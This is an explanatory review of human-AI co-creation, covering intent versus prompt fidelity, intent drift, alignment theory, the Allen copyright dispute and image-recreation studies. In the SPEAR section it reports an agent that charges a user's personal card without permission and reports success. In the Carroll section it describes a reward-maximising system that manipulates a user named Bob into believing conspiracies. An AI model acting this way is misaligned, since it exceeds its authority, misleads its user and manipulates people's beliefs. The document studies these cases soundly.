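# Human-AI collaboration in creative work: do generative tools bring results closer to what people intend?

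## What it means for a generated work to match its maker's intention

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video from a prompt, an instruction usually written in ordinary language. People use them to draft stories and speeches, illustrate books and design advertisements, and they rarely keep the first output. They reword the prompt, choose among variants, edit by hand and run the model again. Researchers call this human-AI collaboration, or co-creation. This effort may not bring the result closer to what people originally meant. Their aims may instead shift towards what the model tends to produce, and they may be happy with the result.

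A woman organising a small jazz concert in a park needs a poster. She has a rough picture in mind of a lawn at dusk, with a few people on blankets, muted colours and plenty of empty space. She types "a poster for a jazz night in the park", and the model returns a saxophonist in neon light above a packed crowd. She finds it too loud, so she adds "calm, evening, few people" and tries again. The new version is calmer, but it has lettering she can't stand. It also has a street lamp that she likes and had never thought of. She keeps the lamp, asks for plainer letters, and makes a few more revisions before she prints one. This basic cycle of prompt, output, judgement and revision is much the same for a wedding speech or a short story.

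An image can fit everything in a prompt and still not be what the person intended. A picture needs definite details, such as the sky, the crowd and the style, that a sentence can omit, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. A prompt that leaves such details open is called underspecified. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. Their example "a robot and its pet in a tree" doesn't specify the kind of pet, the viewpoint or the visual style. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting tool without mentioning one, and what counts as breakfast in "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" depends on the country. Adding words reduces underspecification but never removes it, and the researchers warn that the details a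 model supplies may repeat social stereotypes. One remedy they discuss is to generate a varied set of images, which at least lets the person see that there was a choice.

### Doing what someone means

AI safety researchers usually use the word "alignment" for a system's faithfulness to what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses a deliberately narrow definition, which he set out in writing in 2018 and repeated in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He calls it intent alignment, and it means that the AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do", even if it fails. In his example, an assistant who goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them is still aligned, even though the employer prefers oranges. Similarly, a model could be intent aligned and still return the neon saxophonist, because it knew too little about the organiser or drew badly.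 Whether the finished poster matches the intention depends on the system's knowledge and skill as well as its aim.

On Christiano's account, an aligned assistant would also try to find out what its user wants. In deciding whether to ask, it would weigh the importance of the choice and its own confidence against the nuisance to the user. Drawing out an intention through questions or choices is called elicitation. Christiano conceded that his definition of alignment is imprecise, since nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine or what "what you want" refers to.

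In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might align with, which can lead to different results even for a concert poster. Suppose an organiser asks for a poster with jazz and a park on it, and pictures a quiet lawn at dusk. A system that follows her *instructions* could produce a neon poster, as long as it includes jazz and a park. One that follows her *intentions* would show the quiet lawn at dusk. *Revealed preferences* are those her behaviour shows, so if she has always clicked on bright pictures, she gets a bright poster. *Informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, for instance that pale lettering is unreadable at ten metres. Her *interests* are what is objectively good for her, perhaps a well-attended concert. *Values* concern what the system morally ought to do, which might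 rule out a poster that misleads people about who is playing.

Gabriel illustrates the problem with following instructions literally through King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel endorsed closing what he called the "instruction-intention gap", but did not think alignment should stop there. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. They are also typically partial, because people form plans in outline and fill them in later, a point he took from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

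Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences matter just as much here, since an accepted image is a revealed preference. One is that the same behaviour fits many underlying preferences. Another is that preferences adapt. Gabriel quoted the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had little and so reconcile themselves to little. On a far smaller scale, someone who has seen nine disappointing posters may accept the tenth because she has stopped hoping for the one she pictured, and her click would look the same if the poster had matched it.

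Some developers now train their models to distinguish a request's wording from its meaning. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published on January 22, 2026, that describes the character and behaviour it wants from them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one interprets the request too literally. A user who wants better flow in an essay probably does not want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content interprets the request too liberally. The rule also covers the user's deeper goal and standards they might not mention even if asked.

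Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Askell and Carlsmith also list needless clarifying questions in simple tasks among the faults to avoid. Claude must therefore judge when to ask, which is hard in creative work because almost every request is ambiguous. The constitution is a statement of aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may fall short of them.

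### Where the exchange can go wrong

These definitions describe what a system should aim at, but not where in the cycle a poster begins to depart from what its maker intended. Research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, is more useful for that. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that users of a conventional drawing program choose each operation, such as drawing a line, while users of a generative model describe an outcome and leave the model to determine the operations. The paper divides the alignment of this exchange into three parts.

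*Specification alignment* is agreement on what to make. Given the request "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might first say that it will use JavaScript and HTML and include a way to add and delete items. An image tool could do the same for the poster by listing "night, large crowd, neon" before it draws anything. Specification alignment also includes correcting the user's idea of what the system can do, so a good exchange involves some change in her thinking from the start.

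*Process alignment* is agreement on how to make the work. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. No illustrator works like that, so the organiser's ordinary sense of how to direct a drawing is of little help. She may want to fix the layout while the colours change, or to draw the figures herself. Terry and colleagues note that people making art often want this kind of control for its own sake.

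*Evaluation alignment* concerns whether the user can understand the output and check it against her aim. Terry and colleagues treat images as fairly easy to evaluate, compared with code whose faults may stay hidden. That seems right when the fault is a missing lawn, but it is less clear for tone or for a speech about a friend. It also assumes that she has something to check the output against.

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. They define the "gulf of envisioning" as the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt written with an understanding of what a language model can do with it. Their running example is "Write a toast for Taylor". A useful version of this prompt mentions a best friend, a retirement party, five minutes, some humour and the golf course, so the person must have done much of the planning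 for the toast before writing it. They divide the difficulty into three gaps.

- The *capability gap* is not knowing how to turn a goal into a task that the model can carry out. Someone who cuts two pages to one by hand decides what to drop while writing. Someone who prompts has to decide beforehand, or let the model do it.
- The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of finding words that produce the intended effect, given that small changes of wording can alter the output a great deal.
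- The *intentionality gap* opens when a person states a bare goal and goes straight to judging the result. Having skipped the planning, she has no clear idea of what the text should be about or like, and can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

Recent studies of image generation show the instruction gap from the user's side. Three practitioners interviewed for *reComposer* (2026), all at one large technology company, reported that almost all users were unsure of their prompting strategy. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), creative workers tried text-to-image and image-to-image tasks, and their confidence did not match their understanding of how the tools work. When an image came out wrong, one participant concluded, "It's all about the prompt." People who think this way will keep rewording their prompts even when the problem is the model or an aim they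 have not worked out.

Subramonyam and colleagues also see a danger in iteration. People tend to fixate on early solutions, so a user may polish the first output and never look at very different alternatives. The researchers expect this effect to be stronger in people whose intentions are less developed. They offer this as a theory based on older research on human problem solving and design, not as a measured effect of language models.

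Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still treat the gulf as a core challenge in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, even though models have improved a great deal since 2024. They call for work both on interfaces and on the model's understanding of its user. Better models probably affect the three gaps differently. A model that handles clumsy wording well narrows the instruction gap, but it does much less for someone who has not decided what she wants, and a polished first draft may even remove her reason to decide.

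*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, October 2026) further extends the definition to cover agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps on a user's behalf. It keeps the three parts from Terry and colleagues and adds two that apply over time. *Adaptation* covers what an agent should carry forward from earlier work. *Recalibration* is how people adjust their trust, expectations and habits as they learn what the agent can do. The paper treats alignment as a continuing process in which people and agents "develop, maintain, and repair shared understanding", along with suitable agency and reliance.

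Long and Chilton take their examples from booking flights. In one, an agent finds that the company payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card without asking, and reports success. It has booked the flight, but it has treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. In another, a user says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves $100, and the agent turns this one-off trade-off into a default. An image agent could similarly take a request for "muted colours" for one concert and apply it to every poster the organiser makes. Long and Chilton also note that a user who has adapted to a system is not necessarily better aligned with it. Their position paper does not test its five principles.

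### Matching the prompt and matching the person

Prompt fidelity is how well an output matches the words of the prompt. It is easy to confuse with fidelity to intent, partly because it is so much easier to measure: a program can score how well a picture fits a sentence, with no need to consult the person who typed it. Suppose the organiser asks for "a double bass" when the instrument she has in mind is a cello. A perfect double bass gets full marks for prompt fidelity and is wrong. A cello would lose marks and be right. More often the words are correct and merely thin, as in her first prompt, and then thousands of quite different posters would all score well. (Some systems also rewrite the prompt automatically before they generate, which leaves two sets of words to choose from.)

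Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, surveyed attempts to tune diffusion models towards human preferences and found this confusion at several stages. A system always works on a proxy for the intention, which its developers build from prompts, ratings, choices or clicks, and each of these captures only some of what the person wants. Yan and Cheng sort the goals behind such systems into four groups: attractive or realistic output, faithfulness to the request, fit with an individual's taste, and control over the process. A text-image score measures only faithfulness to the request. Researchers may also tune a model on one automatic score and test it with another that shares the same assumptions. Both scores can then rise while nobody knows whether users are getting what they wanted.

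Asking the user is an improvement, but she may have changed her mind since she began.

### The first gap and the present gap

Suppose an organiser is using a generative model to make a poster, and posters are rated from 0 (bare and quiet) to 10 (crowded and loud). She initially wants a 2, and the model's first output is an 8. After some rounds of prompting, she has come to like a livelier poster, the model has produced a quieter one, and both are at 6. She is satisfied, but the change in her intention closed 4 points of the original 6-point gap, and the change in the output closed only 2.

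There are two correct answers. The *present gap* is the distance between the current output and what the person intends now, and it has fallen from 6 to 0. The *first gap* is the distance between the current output and what she intended before she used the tool, and it has fallen only from 6 to 4. The answers differ because her intention moved 4 points toward the output, while the output moved 2 points toward her intention. A change in either one can close the present gap, but only a change in the output can close the first gap, because her original intention is fixed.

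The same starting point can lead to other endings, and in all of these the user finishes with exactly the poster she now wants:

| What happened | Final intention | Final output | Present gap | First gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They met at 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the output moved | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person moved | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| The person moved away from the first output, and the output followed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

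A satisfaction rating at the end would not tell these four cases apart. To separate them, a researcher needs a record of the intention from before the first output. The last row also shows that a remaining first gap does not prove that the model pulled anyone towards it, because seeing a loud poster made her want an even quieter one. The direction of intent drift, the change in her own intention during the work, therefore matters as well as its size.

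Intentions are rarely a single point. Many are closer to a range ("something calm, I don't mind how"), and some people dispute that any intention exists before the work begins. In *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026), people took pictures with an experimental camera that produces AI-generated images, and those with looser expectations could "backfill" the system's reading of their prompt. This may be drift, where the present gap closes because the person's intention changed, or the image may have been within what they would have accepted all along, and they only filled in a detail they had left open. The practitioners in *reComposer* likewise described creative intent as developing through intermediate results. A study that treats a vague wish as a precise starting intention will count ordinary filling-in as drift.

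Alignment theorists have run into the same problem in a more general form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. They express a person's preferences as a reward function $R_\theta$, a rule that scores each step, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind and can change. Two of the objectives they examine are:

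$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does. The initial reward scores every step by the person's starting state of mind, while the real-time reward scores each step by their state of mind at that step. A tool built to narrow the gap between the work and the person's original intention resembles the initial-reward objective, and one built to narrow the gap between the work and their current intention resembles the real-time objective.

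Maximising either real-time reward or initial reward can go badly wrong. In one toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and every later exposure scores +100. Over any run longer than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him. Maximising the initial reward prevents this if Bob starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one for good. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either tended towards undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

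Carroll and colleagues also found that a different story around the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, and the same is true of the poster. The organiser's 4 points may mean that she learned a quiet poster goes unnoticed on a crowded board, or equally that she got tired. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so the two gaps can show that her intention changed but not whether the change was good. To find that out, someone would have to ask her why it changed, and preferably ask again once the poster has been up for a week. The parallel is limited because Carroll and colleagues worry about systems whose training rewards them for changing people, whereas an image generator can shift her intention without any such incentive, just by showing her something first.

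Several kinds of evidence bear on whether outputs move toward people's intentions or people's intentions move toward the outputs. Philosophers and critics argue over how much of an intention a prompt can convey. Some experiments fix the target by giving people an image to recreate, and others test tools that ask users questions or allow direct edits. In simulated conversations, a program plays the user and reveals its request bit by bit. Writing experiments examine how AI affects an author's meaning and voice, and the variety of work across many authors. Logs, interviews and surveys cover real use, but usually don't record what people wanted before they started.

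## Is there an intention before the work, and can a prompt carry it?

The first gap, between an output and what someone wanted before they began, has a definite size only if they wanted something definite. Philosophers, designers and critics disagree about whether people usually do. Most technical work on prompting assumes that a maker starts with a picture in mind and that the tool should recover it. In an older tradition, philosophers and design researchers argue that people largely find out what they want by making the thing. Some critics of generative AI, such as the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, worry instead that a prompt settles too few of the choices that make up a work, whatever its author had in mind.

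### Recovering a picture that already exists

The usual definition of "prompt engineering" implies that a person's intention exists before the work, as engineers assume. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office report on whether the law protects AI-generated work, describes prompt engineering as crafting prompts to elicit a desired result. On this view the intention is latent, meaning that it exists but the system has only signs of it, such as the words someone typed and the images they turned down. Engineers can then treat the intention as an unknown quantity and estimate it, and some have built formal models that do so. The assumption also makes it easy to define failure as a result that still differs from what the person intended.

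Christa Laser, one of the more than 10,000 people and organisations who sent the Office comments, wrote that generative AI often carries out a person's direction towards an outcome "pre-dreamed in the human mind".

Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office contains an unusually full first-person account of working this way. He sued after the Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney and which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says that he "initially envisioned" women in Victorian dresses wearing space helmets. He wanted them singing opera on a grand stage, with a large round window behind them.

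Midjourney returned four images for each prompt. Allen worked out which of his instructions had taken effect, then reworded, added or deleted instructions. He kept track of how individual words and their order affected the images. He compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps missing the shot. He repeated this process at least 624 times, and estimates that generating and reviewing the images took about 114 hours.

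The best argument that people have an intention before the work begins is how readily they reject results. The concert organiser who pictured a quiet lawn knew at once that the neon saxophonist was wrong, and she could hardly have known that without something to compare it to. Someone who rejects hundreds of rounds of images presumably has some standard.

But rejecting an image is much easier than specifying one. A person can know that a neon crowd is wrong without being able to say, or even picture, what would be right. Such rejections leave a range of acceptable results, which may be wide. Allen's case suggests an aim that several pictures could have met. By his own account, he was "somewhat satisfied" with one set of four images, finished three pictures and then chose the one he liked most. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary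 Judgment* (2026), his attorney described the first image he accepted as "similar to what he intended".

Allen wrote his complaint two years after making the image, and having had an early, detailed vision would help his case. His account may well be accurate, but anyone who had looked at a couple of thousand images on the same theme would struggle to separate the picture they began with from the ones they saw along the way.

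### Finding out by making

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood denied that art needs a plan of this kind. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he distinguished art from craft. A craftsman knows what he is going to make before he makes it, as a joiner knows the dimensions of a table. An artist expressing an emotion starts with little more than a sense of being stirred up and learns what the emotion is by expressing it, so nobody, including the artist, could specify the work in advance.

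Collingwood thought that a planned work could be art, but that the plan isn't what makes it art. A portrait painter who owes the sitter a good likeness, for example, is practising a craft and may produce art as well. Collingwood also thought that painters see something in a subject before they start, but very little compared with what they come to see as they paint.

But Collingwood also held that a work of art exists first in the imagination, so a composer can have a finished tune in his head before anyone plays it. Someone could likewise do all the exploring mentally, then use a generator to reproduce what they had imagined. His theory therefore allows a finished conception before the first prompt, even though it rules out a plan that precedes the creative work.

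Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, described design as a conversation with the materials of a situation. His central example in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) is Petra, an architecture student who can't fit the shape of her school building to a sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, tells her to impose a geometry on the site, even an arbitrary one, since she can break it open later. He then draws and talks through the consequences. Each move has intended and unintended effects, and he judges both before making the next one. By the end, Petra has a different problem from the one she brought in.

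Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross looked for the same pattern under more controlled conditions in *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001). They gave nine experienced industrial designers the same assignment, a litter system for Dutch trains, and recorded them thinking aloud. The designers developed the problem and the solution together rather than settling the problem first. A partial idea for a solution changed how they understood the problem, and the new understanding suggested further ideas. Several noticed, for instance, that newspapers were a large part of the litter, and that dealing with them separately changed the task. The study shows that goals shift during skilled work without AI, so a shift in someone's goal is not in itself a sign that a tool has interfered, although nine experts working on one open-ended brief can't establish how common this is in everyday tasks such as making a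 birthday card.

Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, extends this line of thought to generative tools. He argues that meaning and creativity arise through the exchange between person and system, and that researchers can't tell from finished outputs how the two adapted to each other. He proposes that they study the whole interaction, including how it drifts. The paper offers a framework and does not test whether people end up with work they would endorse.

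This tradition has a problem, at least when people apply it to AI, because it lets any result count as a success. If what the organiser wants is whatever she wants when she stops, then every satisfied user got what they wanted, and no tool could ever steer anyone away from it.

A generator also differs from clay and paper, which can resist and surprise people but don't supply typical content of their own. Quist sees the consequences of his own line when he draws on paper, but when the organiser adds "calm, evening, few people", she gets back a finished sky, a typeface and a street lamp, most of which owe more to the model's training than to anything she did. Schön's evidence makes it likely that changing one's mind during the work is normal and often good, but it doesn't show that a change prompted by a generator is equally good.

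In most everyday uses, people probably start with some firm requirements (the concert is on Friday, and it must not look like a nightclub) and a rough feeling, but haven't considered many of the details. The requirements are a real target, but there may be no prior intention to recover for the rest.

### Telling an endorsed change from an induced one

Suppose the organiser ends up wanting a livelier poster than she first pictured. This change is *endorsed* if she would stand by it even knowing how it came about. It is *induced* if the tool's output caused it, and she would have wanted something else had the output been different.

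A tool can induce a change that the user endorses. The street lamp came from the model, but she is delighted with it and would defend it. A change is harmful when the tool induced it and she would not endorse it, so showing that the tool caused it is not enough to show harm.

Causation is the easier half because an experiment can measure it. Researchers could take people with similar starting intentions, show half of them a crowded first image and the other half an empty lawn, and compare their final posters. If the people shown the crowd make busier posters, the first image influenced them. This measures the effect on groups, but nobody can observe what a particular organiser would have wanted if she had seen the other image.

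Endorsement is harder to establish, but philosophers have suggested tests that carry over quite well. Roughly, in John Christman's 1991 account of autonomy, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. For the poster, this means telling the organiser that she began to like lively designs after seeing eight in a row, and finding out whether she minds enough to want to start again.

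Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) distinguishes preferences that people adapt to fit narrow options from preferences they learn. Adapted preferences tend to reverse when the missing option comes back, while learned ones tend to stay. This suggests a rough experiment in which someone makes a very good version of the quiet lawn at dusk that she described before she began, and puts it beside her final poster. If she chooses the lawn, she had only settled for the poster. If she keeps the lively poster because a quiet one would go unnoticed on that noticeboard, she has more likely learned something.

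Neither test is conclusive. She may prefer the final poster because she spent an evening on it. A more thorough influence is also more likely to pass tests of this sort. In the toy example from Carroll and colleagues, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then happily endorse having become one. It helps to ask beforehand as well. If she says at the start that she welcomes surprises in the details but wants the mood left alone, she has agreed to a street lamp but not to a new mood. That still leaves hard cases, because some of the best changes of mind are ones people would have refused in advance.

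### How much a prompt can settle

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. By his estimate, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, since a writer chooses almost every word, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. The program has to supply the rest. He thinks it can either average the choices other writers have made, which gives bland text, or imitate a particular writer, which gives derivative text. He thinks the same holds for pictures, although a painter's choices are harder to count.

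Chiang argues that the artistry lies in how the large and small choices relate to each other, so he rejects the objection that the hundred choices in a prompt are the important ones. In his view, a person can't make the large choices and delegate the small ones. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with another of the same meaning and end up with an equally entertaining book. If he is right, a prompt could convey the whole plot and still lose much of what made the novel work.

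Chiang concedes that someone who used tens of thousands of words, over many sessions, to control an image in fine detail could deserve to be called an artist. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for a gallery exhibition. Miller has said that later versions of DALL-E did not give him comparable results. Chiang suspects that companies, which sell the promise of good images for little effort, have little reason to serve such users. So for images, his argument is largely about how much control the products offer.

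He is more doubtful about prose. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he said that a writer's medium is sentences and that he did not know what a technology for greater control over sentences would look like.

The journalist Matteo Wong replied within a week in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), which points to celebrated art that involved few choices or deliberately gave them up. The maker of one famous collage dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell. Salvador Dalí shot ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Critics once mocked the Impressionists for paintings that took less labour than academic realism.

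These are good counterexamples to a definition of art, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a short prompt can carry an intention, because a person who drops paper on the floor is choosing not to control where it lands. Wong's more relevant point is that people need not ask a model for a complete work. They can use it to try out colour schemes or to play a character, and make many of their choices outside the prompt.

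Chiang also counts all choices equally. The organiser cares a lot about the crowd, the colours and the empty space, and not at all about the pattern on the blankets. If nearly everything she cares about fits into forty words, it hardly matters that the model made thousands of other decisions. A poet, by contrast, may care about every comma. The disagreement is over how much of a work its maker cares about, which surely varies by person and by kind of work. A maker may also not realise that a detail matters until seeing it done badly, as happened to the organiser with the lettering.

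### The Copyright Office on prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office reached a conclusion close to Chiang's on legal grounds. American copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The Office found that, with the technology generally available in January 2025, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, because prompts convey ideas and the system largely determines how to express them.

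To illustrate, its staff asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of stylistic instructions that included "highly detailed wood". The image had the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. Gemini also filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the paper. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

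The U.S. Copyright Office relied on older cases about people who hire others. In one, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, which an appeals court held did not amount to authorship. In another, a man gave a printer specific directions for rescaling and relettering a set of maps. The court held that the man was the author because the printer's work was close to transcription. The Office judged that a model responding to prompts is more like the sculptor than the printer, but allowed that future systems might give users enough control to change that conclusion.

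Some experts who commented disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception.

The Office found that revising the prompt made no difference, and compared it to "re-rolling" dice. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. A publishers' association instead compared it to a painter's dabbing at the canvas until the picture matches the vision in her head.

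Some arithmetic shows what is at stake between these comparisons. Allen's 624 rounds produced about 2,500 images. Suppose that his wording made no difference, and that each image simply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one he would accept. The chance of at least one acceptable image would be

$$1 - 0.999^{2496} \approx 0.92$$

So Allen could well have got an image he accepted through persistence alone, and a large number of rounds is not evidence that his prompts steered the results. A rise in the share of acceptable images as he went on would be evidence of steering. Allen says he learned how to make the program respond, which would have that effect, but he refused to show the Office his prompts.

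The U.S. Copyright Office argued in court that nothing in the record shows Allen's first 623 prompts influencing how Midjourney processed the last one. That is a fair point about the software, but it doesn't account for what Allen says he learned, which would have gone into his wording.

Its lawyers also used Midjourney's own documentation from the period. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve different pitchers. Midjourney advised users to write short, simple sentences and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. So, at least in that version, adding words did not reliably give users more control.

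### Why the Office refused Allen's image

Allen applied for registration in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The press had covered his prize, so the examiner asked how he had made the image. He described his prompts in general terms and said that disclosing them would be like explaining a magic trick. He had also edited the Midjourney image in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program.

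The examiner accepted that Allen had added creative work of his own, and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to that work. Allen declined. The U.S. Copyright Office refused the application in December 2022 and upheld the refusal twice in 2023. Its stated reason was that the picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, which Allen would not exclude from his claim. Using AI did not in itself disqualify the picture, and the Office says he "likely could have" registered it with a disclaimer.

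Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Each side has asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, Allen in August 2025 and the government in January 2026. *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a May 28 note from the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the case as still pending. Another firm, McBrayer, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled since then.

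A ruling may not settle much about current tools. The government told the court that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The case is separate from Stephen Thaler's, in which he sought copyright for an image he attributed to a machine alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

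Other people have registered AI-assisted images. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by Kent Keirsey, head of the image-software company Invoke. Keirsey made the image by selecting and regenerating areas of a generated picture dozens of times. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. The Office had already applied similar reasoning to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the individual Midjourney images.

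For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova gave the system a line drawing as well as a prompt. The drawn outline of a mask, its features and the flowers growing from it are clearly visible in the output. The copyright registration covers those human-made elements but not the realistic shading that the system added.

These cases differ from Allen's mainly in where the person's choices appear, and less in how much effort they made. Keirsey chose which elements to include and where to place them, and Kashtanova's lines are visible in the picture. Allen spent his hours mainly on wording prompts and selecting results, and the Office treats both as too far removed from the image. His Photoshop work might have qualified, but he sought copyright in the whole picture.

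### Authorship is not fidelity

The legal question in the Allen case is who determined the details of the picture. Fidelity depends on whether those details are what the person wanted, so the case is not an official finding that prompts can't convey what people mean.

A picture can match what someone wanted without that person being its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, and finds exactly that in a gallery. The buyer still hasn't painted anything. Likewise, the government's lawyers quote the statement that Allen's image was similar to what he intended, but deny that he was its author.

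A person can also be the author of a result they didn't intend. In a 1951 case about engravings, a court imagined an engraver whose hand jerks at a clap of thunder and who decides to keep the result. He made the mark and may copyright it. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons similarly about Jackson Pollock, who didn't control where every drop of paint landed but did choose the colours, layers and movements. The Office judges authorship by how much control the person has, and an unpredictable result can still be theirs.

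Countries also choose different legal thresholds. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion because it found that the user's more than 150 prompts and later adjustments reflected personal expression. Allen reported using about four times as many prompts. The different outcomes are therefore poor evidence of how well prompts carry intentions.

Some of the facts the Office collected bear on fidelity. The missing wood is a failure to follow the prompt, although one image from early 2025 is weak evidence of how often that happens now, and newer models probably do it less. The cat's breed and expression are different because the prompt didn't specify them.

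### What each view predicts

If people start with a definite picture, they should be able to describe or sketch it before seeing any output, in enough detail for a stranger to judge whether an image matches. The description should stay the same during the session. Two people who begin with the same picture should end up with similar images even if the model's first attempts differ. Better questions and more rounds should shrink the first gap. And when people are offered the image they originally described, they should accept it.

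If intentions form in the making, people's early descriptions should lack detail and change in response to what they see. The result might come to match what they want now while still differing from what they first had in mind. They should still prefer their final version when they can have the original instead, and be able to give reasons that concern the work. Someone who writes one long prompt and sees nothing until the end should find it harder to say what they wanted than someone who worked through several versions.

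The result may depend on the first image either because the image led to a welcome discovery or because it exerted an unwelcome pull. Offering the original option again distinguishes the two explanations.

If Chiang is right, longer prompts should help at first and then less and less, because most of the choices in a work are never put into words. Repeating the same prompt should keep producing images that differ in ways its author cares about. Drawing on the picture or regenerating one part of it should help more than adding another paragraph of description, and makers who care about small details should be the least satisfied with text alone. Different people's work should be most alike in the details nobody specified, since the model filled those in.

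## Experiments in which people try to recreate a given image

Researchers can avoid the dispute about prior intentions by giving participants an intention. In these experiments, participants look at a target picture and write prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. Because everyone knows in advance what a perfect result looks like, researchers can measure the gap between intention and result as the distance between the two images.

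Recreating a given image is a favourable case for prompting. Participants can check any detail of the picture on screen at any time, whereas the concert organiser has only a rough idea of a lawn at dusk. If people can't get a generator to reproduce a picture they can see, they have little hope of getting it to produce one they half imagine. But success with a visible picture wouldn't show that they can do the harder task.

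### How to score similarity

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a figure slightly changes thousands of pixels and hardly matters to a viewer. Researchers now tend to pass both pictures through a neural network and compare the results. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists, $a$ and $b$, point in the same direction:

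$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

An exact copy scores 1. Because CLIP was trained on text as well as images, its scores reflect what a picture shows as well as how it looks. Jahani and colleagues repeated their main analyses with DreamSim, a newer measure designed to follow human judgements of visual similarity more closely. The two scores correlated at 0.76 and led to the same main conclusions.

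In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores agree with people's judgments. They asked students to rank their own ten attempts from most to least like the target, then compared this ranking with a program's. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and values between 0.5 and 0.75 conventionally count as moderate.

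| Measure | What it compares | Agreement with students' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Features from several layers of an image network | 0.69 |
| CLIP, smaller version | Embeddings | 0.62 |
| CLIP, larger version | Embeddings | 0.53 |
| ImageHash | A short code computed from each image | 0.25 |

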